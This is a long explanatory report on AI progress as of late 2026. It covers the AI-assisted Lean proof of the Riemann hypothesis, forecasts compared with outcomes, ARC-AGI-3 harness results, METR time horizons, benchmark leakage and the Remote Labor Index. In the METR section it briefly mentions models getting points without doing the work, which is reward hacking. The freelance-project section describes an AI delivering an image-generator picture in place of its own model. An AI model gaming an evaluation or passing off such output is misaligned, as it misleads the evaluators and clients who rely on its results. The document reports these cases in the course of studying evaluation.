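ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½.

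The positions of the zeros control how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard smooth estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

for every x above 2,657. Up to one million, for example, the estimate gives about 78,628 primes and there are 78,498, so the error is about 130. The formula allows at most 550. Before the proof, nobody could rule out much larger errors for enormous values of x.

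Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, without an ordinary paper. He put its length at more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). No one could read that in a reasonable time, but a small program called a kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms. People only need to make sure that the final line states the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking programs are sound.

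Mathematicians and programmers did this within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis earlier, as part of Lean's main mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written separately in different programming languages, accepted the result. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

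This proof was a joint effort. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises an account in which Alpöge chose the direction of the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The search started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where Alpöge might be able to combine two ideas. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof of what AI can do alone. A third mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI, which others are still checking. If it is correct, the hypothesis could also be proved without AI in 2026.

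### What forecasters had expected in mathematics

AI solved two Millennium problems sooner than almost anyone expected, and while it still could not fold laundry as fast as a shop worker. In the 2023 survey, solving a Millennium problem had the latest predicted date of all 39 tasks. That date was even later than the 2047 date for HLMI, although HLMI means that machines can do every task, including this one. The two forecasts are less inconsistent than they look, because questions were assigned at random and mostly different people answered the two. Still, as a group the researchers treated a Millennium problem as harder than everything else that people do for a living.

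The LEAP panel answered a similar question between August 18 and September 15, 2025, estimating the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median expert gave 60% (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The highest quarter of forecasts were at least 81%, and the lowest quarter were at most 30%.

The answer came within about a year. If each of the fifteen years had the same chance p, the median expert's 60% implies that 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.6, so p is about 6%. On the same assumption, an expert who gave 81% would have put the chance at about 10% a year, so even the optimists would probably have been surprised by how soon the answer came.

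Other forecasters did no better. In November 2025, 230 people answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 38% chance that it would. On a second Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median answer in mid-2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question is stricter because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

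The proof's implications for AI in general are much less clear. Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, and he compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams suggests that the ability needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so a model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

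Deep Blue could only play chess, which is a reason to take this second possibility seriously. The comparison is imperfect, because Claude is a general model that can also draft a contract. But Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the ability to prove theorems comes with the ability to plan and act in the world, and the theorem alone is not enough to show that.

### Forecasts for 2025

Short-term forecasts of test scores are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of school and university subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

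In late 2025 the LEAP experts made the same kind of error. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by at least one model from three to five. A difference of a few problems is weak evidence that AI is years ahead of schedule.

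People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of them were recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the predicted gain |
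|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

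The starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, so about a third of the participants made their forecasts without knowing about it. Based on the explanations some participants gave, Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecast was too low because forecasters failed to extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

Forecasts about effects outside the tests were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was closer to $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the higher figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise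 its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't show that a forecaster's date for HLMI is right, because those who expected HLMI later predicted the scores as well as those who expected it sooner. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland notes that good score forecasts would "naively" suggest that the group's HLMI date, 2030, is also about right. High scores may also be weak evidence of how well AI does real work. Epoch AI points out that the research problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most real AI research.

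### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might progress. In the story, AI takes over all programming and then becomes far better than people at virtually everything, both during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's numbers for 2025 with what happened.

The pace of progress on each prediction was estimated relative to the scenario. If a score took twelve months to make a gain predicted to take six, its pace was 50%. The average pace across types of prediction was about 65%, or about 75% in a preliminary update from July 2026.

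Some of the scenario's predictions were too fast and others were about right. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company reached the predicted valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June. The length of programming task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 66% of the pace in the originally published curve. That curve contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

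The average is therefore less reliable than a single percentage makes it look. Lifland and Kokotajlo would have got 75% in February as well if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of types. They also graded their own predictions, though they published the numbers in a spreadsheet and gave themselves only 65%.

The scenario runs for about 2.7 years, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would take 2.7/0.65, or about 4.2 years, and end in mid-2029. At 75%, they would end in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved the later end of this range to mid-2030.

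This calculation assumes that the later part of the story will run at the same relative pace as the first part. But the predictions for 2025 describe better agents, higher revenue and bigger data centres, which many people expected. Grading them hardly tests the disputed claim, which is that AI would then speed up its own development so much that everything else follows within a year.

These records suggest that most experts expected AI research to progress more slowly than it did, enthusiasts were roughly right, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. These comparisons are useful for predicting next year's test scores.

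### Which tasks came early

The 2016 respondents thought that AI would be able to drive trucks in 2027 and work in shops in 2031, about two decades before it could match the best students at the Putnam. Instead, AI matched those students first, decades earlier than predicted, and it also discovered major proofs decades early. It is several years behind the prediction for laundry and has only a year left to meet the one for trucks.

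Mathematics suits machines not only because answers can be checked automatically, but also because a mistake wastes only computing time and 10,000 agents can try different ideas at once. A robot learning to fold shirts has to handle real cloth at ordinary speed, and a robot learning surgery cannot be allowed to fail thousands of times on patients. The internet also contains far more written mathematics than recordings of what a hand feels as it moves along a seam.

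People misjudged the order in which AI would gain abilities because they assumed that what is hard for people would also be hard for machines. Few people can do research in mathematics, while nearly everyone can fold a shirt. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in the 1980s that abstract reasoning tends to be easier for machines than movement and perception. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and perception but very little time to improve abstract reasoning.

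The ease of checking results doesn't fully explain which tasks machines learned on time. They learned to translate and write school essays roughly when predicted, using the huge amount of human text available, even though neither task has an exact test of correctness. The same text is available for learning to write a bestselling novel, but a bestseller has to hold a reader's interest over hundreds of pages, and no program can reliably score that.

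### Why the final date remains open

The mathematical results do not by themselves show that human-level AI will also arrive decades early. One problem is that, as of December 2026, a prediction for 2050 has either come true early or is still open, whereas a prediction for 2022 could already be late. Simply counting early and late results in the table would therefore exaggerate how often the long-range forecasts were too cautious.

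A single result is also weak evidence of which forecasters are reliable. Suppose someone equally trusted two LEAP experts, one who gave an 81% chance of a Millennium problem being solved by 2040 and one who gave 30%. After the event, the first expert deserves 0.81/(0.81 + 0.30), or 73%, of that trust, and the second 27%. That is a real change, but it doesn't refute the second expert, because events with a 30% chance happen often. The second Millennium result adds less evidence than the first, since the same advances in language models made both possible. Sarma and colleagues complain more generally that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are reliable.

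The most important limit comes from the definition of HLMI. Since it requires every task, its date is the date of the last task that machines master:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

If AI proves a theorem in 2026 instead of 2050 but still can't perform surgery until 2055, the date when it can do every task doesn't change. Progress on the slowest tasks, such as surgery and other skilled physical work, would be much better evidence about that date than another famous proof. Early results in mathematics could still bring the date forward if the same abilities let AI speed up research on robots and on AI itself.

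## What tests of current systems show

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He cited Astra's skill at operating a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

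*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society compared Astra's results with tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found evidence that Astra has several of the abilities researchers associate with general intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on others.

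Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected that people would soon find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra by. Without such a definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

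Astra is not high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because that definition includes physical work. It might meet the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

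### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, was more cautious about Astra's score than Brockman was. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation calls the result a major milestone but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so it designs its tests to measure how well a system learns with as little help as possible from what it already knows.

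ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions, see what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a separate trial where Astra could write and run its own programs, it built a maze solver for this game, then added the combat rules, and then modelled how the patrols moved.

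ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for skill at puzzles. As a group, people can solve all of the games, but not everyone can solve every one. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical person's performance.

When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game, but only the notes the model chooses to write carry over from one request to the next. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and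 compresses older material when the conversation becomes too long.

The difference is a little like that between a player who forgets everything after each turn except what is written in a notebook, and one who can remember earlier turns. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six settings that control how much it reasons before acting. Four of them are shown here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
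|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. Evidently it could work out the games with little reasoning per turn, as long as it kept its earlier conclusions. With the standard harness, its score depended heavily on effort, probably because it had to reason well to take good notes or to recover what it had lost.

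Constantin (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. For ARC-AGI-3, this criticism seems too strong because the two harnesses differ in how they handle memory, and the adapted one preserves the model's own reasoning about the game.

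The score on the standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all play under the same conditions. The score on the adapted harness better shows what a customer can get from the model. It is arguably also better for comparing the model with people, because they could remember their earlier thoughts as they played. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

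By November, models from three companies had perfect or near-perfect scores. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. It appears to have used the adapted harness for these models.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. At maximum effort with the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. People were still much cheaper. Astra's best standard run cost $26,098, enough to pay for about 2,000 human attempts at about $12.78 per game, before bonuses.

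Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, was pleased by how Astra played the games. Its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it had invented. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games can't show how well the ability would carry over to such tasks, because their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and every game has a definite goal.

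Earlier ARC results are a reason for caution about how far such success extends. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, each of which at least two ordinary people solved without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best commercial model scored 37.6% on it in December 2025, by ARC Prize's count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. But in July, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which also tests unfamiliar problems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen rapidly since then, although a different harness may account for part of the rise.

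### Exams and computer tasks

Other benchmarks test knowledge and practical skills. This table shows the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September, as listed by the AGI Society.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | None for this tier |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many academic subjects | 57.2%, with tools | None for the whole exam |
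| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks in ordinary computer programs | 72.6% | About 72% on the original OSWorld, which is a different test |
| AutomationBench | Automate business processes across several programs | 41.4% | None reported with the score |

FrontierMath problems have answers, such as large numbers, that a program can check and that are very hard to guess. The nearest thing to a human baseline is a contest Epoch AI held in 2025, in which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems from the easier tiers. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Specialists with weeks to work would do much better, so the contest doesn't measure the best human performance. But Astra's score on the hardest tier leaves little doubt that it solves such problems faster and over a wider range of mathematics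 than any one person could.

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions written by specialists. The organisers kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, so the first models tested were bound to do badly. No person could answer most of the questions, since they range from classics to organic chemistry. Even someone with unlimited knowledge might not score 100%, since FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions.

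OSWorld tests whether a model can use a computer as an office worker does, by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. On the original version, computer science students who didn't know the programs completed about 72% of tasks, and AI reached the same level in 2025. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 cannot be compared with the students' score because that version uses a new set of tasks.

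On these figures, Astra is close to perfect at research-level mathematics problems but fails more than half the time at automating business processes. It is usually much easier to find people who can automate business processes than people who can do research-level mathematics. The scores are not directly comparable, because designers can make any test harder, but a person who did as well as Astra in mathematics would rarely do as badly at automating business processes.

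### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores also become uninformative as models approach 100%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead expresses ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, was to speed up a program for simulating trades by rewriting it for graphics chips without changing what it does. It took people about eight hours.

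If several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt. If three people took one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is about 2.3 hours.

The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs, in case the model found a way to get the points without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. One way to write this curve is

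P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit for some model is h = 8 hours and β = 1.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

The 50% horizon is therefore eight hours and the 80% horizon two hours. In general, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, h, divided by 4^(1/β). If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the same model's 80% horizon would be half an hour. For someone who wants to hand over work without checking it closely, the 80% figure is more useful than the 50% figure. An even higher threshold would be better, but measuring it would require many more tasks.

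METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would often need much less time.

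### The latest horizons

GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do tasks that take two to three hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR, in its update of November 20, 2026, put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. The length of task that models can do has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year, from 40 hours in November 2026 to 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in November 2027.

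Even Cotra, who is close to the measurements through her work at METR, underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. In January, she predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, that forecast already looked much too low to her (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

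The growth in time horizons is better established than their length. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed differed in speed from typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured as one working week could then be anything from two days to more than two weeks. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts. Counting them would increase the estimated task lengths and raise the horizons by 28–47%.

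Doublings of a model's time horizon may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model can double its time horizon several times within the 2 to 30 minute range without improving much. Current models are far beyond that range, so this effect cannot explain their recent gains.

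### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast but increasingly hard to measure, partly because few tasks remain that models fail. METR had warned in May that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Suppose the ten longest tasks each take 16 hours and β is again 1. A model that completes seven of them would have a horizon of about 37 hours, and completing one more would raise it to 64 hours. Both horizons are far longer than any task METR has tested. Cotra reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates for recent models are also more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the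 horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as the November update does, but METR then needs to know how long those tasks take people. To time five experts on a one-month task, it would have to employ them for five months in total, and some would give up. Most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates, according to Faisal. This means the new horizons depend partly on guesses about how long people would take.

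METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. However, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

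The gap matters because METR chose these tasks for their relevance to AI research, where someone has to decide which experiment is worth running before anyone can run it. The gap is also consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which estimates that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are more than 30 times shorter than those extrapolated from METR's tests. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to self-contained technical tasks with a clear measure of success. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

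### Scoring intelligence as a whole

Each test covers only part of what people can do, so some researchers have tried to combine many abilities into one score. Hendrycks and colleagues use a leading psychological theory of human abilities to divide intelligence into ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each part is worth 10%, and a system scores 100% if it matches a well-educated adult on every part.

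GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% on this measure, and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. If a user spends an afternoon teaching it how an office works, the next conversation will start without that information unless other software has saved notes.

The equal weights are hard to defend. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and a system could score 90% with no lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and compare such a system to a person with amnesia. If they had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. Multiplying would suit a job that needs every ability, and adding would suit a collection of jobs that each need one. No single number suits both, so the profile of ten scores is more useful than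 the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide a missing ability by using another to make up for it. For example, a model that can take in a very long text can reread its notes each time instead of remembering. Whether this counts as memory is much the same question as which ARC-AGI-3 score to believe. The difference may not matter to a customer as long as the work gets done, but it matters more over months of work, when the notes become too long to reread.

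Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had earlier analysed AlphaGo's progress, took a different approach in December 2024. They listed ten demanding tasks and made a bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, with Brundage betting that it would. The tasks were:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and the characters' motives
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making anything up
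- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of faultless code from a description in ordinary language
- write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

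Three of the ten tasks call for prize-winning work, so an AI system cannot complete eight without doing at least one of them. Hardly any human could pass. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but a system could fail and still be as capable as an ordinary person.

Astra's results are relevant to some of these tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task fairly closely, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. Another task requires putting any proof into a checkable form, and OpenAI used Astra to do this for the Navier–Stokes proof. But a stronger internal model had found that proof, and the AGI Society cautions against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. Ten narrow systems could together pass all ten tasks without any of them being general.

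### The case that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026, seven months before Brockman's remark, *Nature* published the most prominent argument that AI already has human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, wrote the comment, titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*.

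Chen and colleagues point out that we call people intelligent without requiring them to be perfect or skilled at everything. An excellent physicist may speak only one language and be unable to cook. We recognise intelligence in people when what they do shows enough breadth and depth. Language models hold conversations, pass examinations in many subjects, write working programs and help with research. In a 2025 study of the imitation game, judges who talked to GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that we would not hesitate to call a person with such a record intelligent, so we should apply the same standard to machines. Since they wrote, Astra's results on unfamiliar games and the proofs of famous problems have strengthened the evidence.

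The best reply is that the same results can mean different things in a person and in a machine, as they did with chess. Language models are far more general than Deep Blue, but they can still do well on one test and badly on a related one when a person would not. GPT-5.6, for example, scored 92.5% on one ARC test and 7.8% on the next.

Current systems are also weak at learning on the job. A new employee who starts out useless may be good within a month, while a model with fixed weights depends on whatever notes the software around it keeps. Such a model could still be intelligent, as people with severe amnesia are. But few employers could use someone with severe amnesia for a job that takes months to learn, and the ability to do such jobs is much of what people expect from human-level AI.

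Much of the disagreement is therefore about which standard to use. Chen and colleagues may be right that current systems have general intelligence comparable to an individual person's. But HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task, and no individual person comes close to that either. A forecaster can accept Chen and colleagues' argument and still expect HLMI to be twenty years away.

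### Leaks, tuning and the choice of tasks

Test scores can also overstate the ability being tested. Models train on a large part of the internet, which may include the test's questions. If a model can solve half of a test's questions but has seen the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. For this reason, *ARC Prize 2025* explains, ARC Prize reports its record scores only on tasks it has not published. Hidden questions don't remove the problem entirely, because a model can learn the style of a test from the published examples. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

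A company can also train for a particular test without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot* describes how this could have worked with METR's earlier task set. Only 14 of the tasks took people between about one and a half and three and a half hours, many of them were hacking contests, and descriptions of the tasks were public. If training on hacking contests had helped a model complete three more of the 14, its success rate in that range would have risen by 21 percentage points, and its horizon would have grown without any improvement in other kinds of work. The post does not show that any company did this. Agreement between tests that share no tasks is the best protection, and the rise since 2025 appears in mathematics, puzzles, games and software.

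The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. A benchmark needs answers that a program or a marker can score quickly and consistently. Developers can also use reinforcement learning most easily on such tasks, because the check that gives a mark can also give a reward. High scores on them are real achievements, but they come from the part of human work where training works best. Benchmarks leave out tasks such as persuading a reluctant client or choosing a research topic because nobody knows how to score them this way, and models are probably worse at them for the same reason. METR's new judgement tasks are an attempt to fill this gap, but each answer takes up an expert's time, so there are only a few. Faisal notes that this is enough to find a weakness but too few to predict how fast it will disappear.

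## How current systems do at real work

Because benchmarks leave out much of what people are paid to do, researchers have begun to study paid work directly. Some give AI whole projects that clients had commissioned from professionals, and others measure how much more people produce when they use AI. In October 2025 the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, and by November 2026 the best model could complete about 40%.

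### The Remote Labor Index

These figures come from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 freelance projects assembled by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) hired 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They checked the samples and discarded most of them, then added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. Each project includes a written brief, the client's files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Many of the projects involve video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture or sound.

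Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversations with the client, as well as open-ended jobs that last for months. They also left out most kinds of writing, because AI could already do many such projects. Leaving out teams and clients makes the index easier than remote work as a whole, but leaving out writing makes it harder, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work.

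Three trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. In the first round, reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable marking than it seems, because two reviewers who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Later checks are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success, and two of them re-marked a random sample of 50 projects without finding any good work that the reviewers had rejected.

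The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results from mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the results from November. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| When | Model or agent | Projects completed, out of 240 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
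| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The index's selection of 240 projects could, by chance, have raised or lowered Fable 5.2's score by about six points, which is much less than its 20-point lead.

One early success was a pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook. The client supplied pictures of dishes and wanted the ads to show them with a slogan, a 20% discount and a coupon code. Manus did this with an image generator, and reviewers accepted the result. In another project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of a flat, and wanted an accurate plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made this with an image generator rather than from its 3D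 model, which was a misshapen block. Fable 5 did noticeably better, though a client would still have rejected its work.

Better harnesses and bigger budgets explain part of the rise in scores. In 2025, agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours, access to more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, not far below the median fee of $200. But the models themselves also improved, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in the same round of tests.

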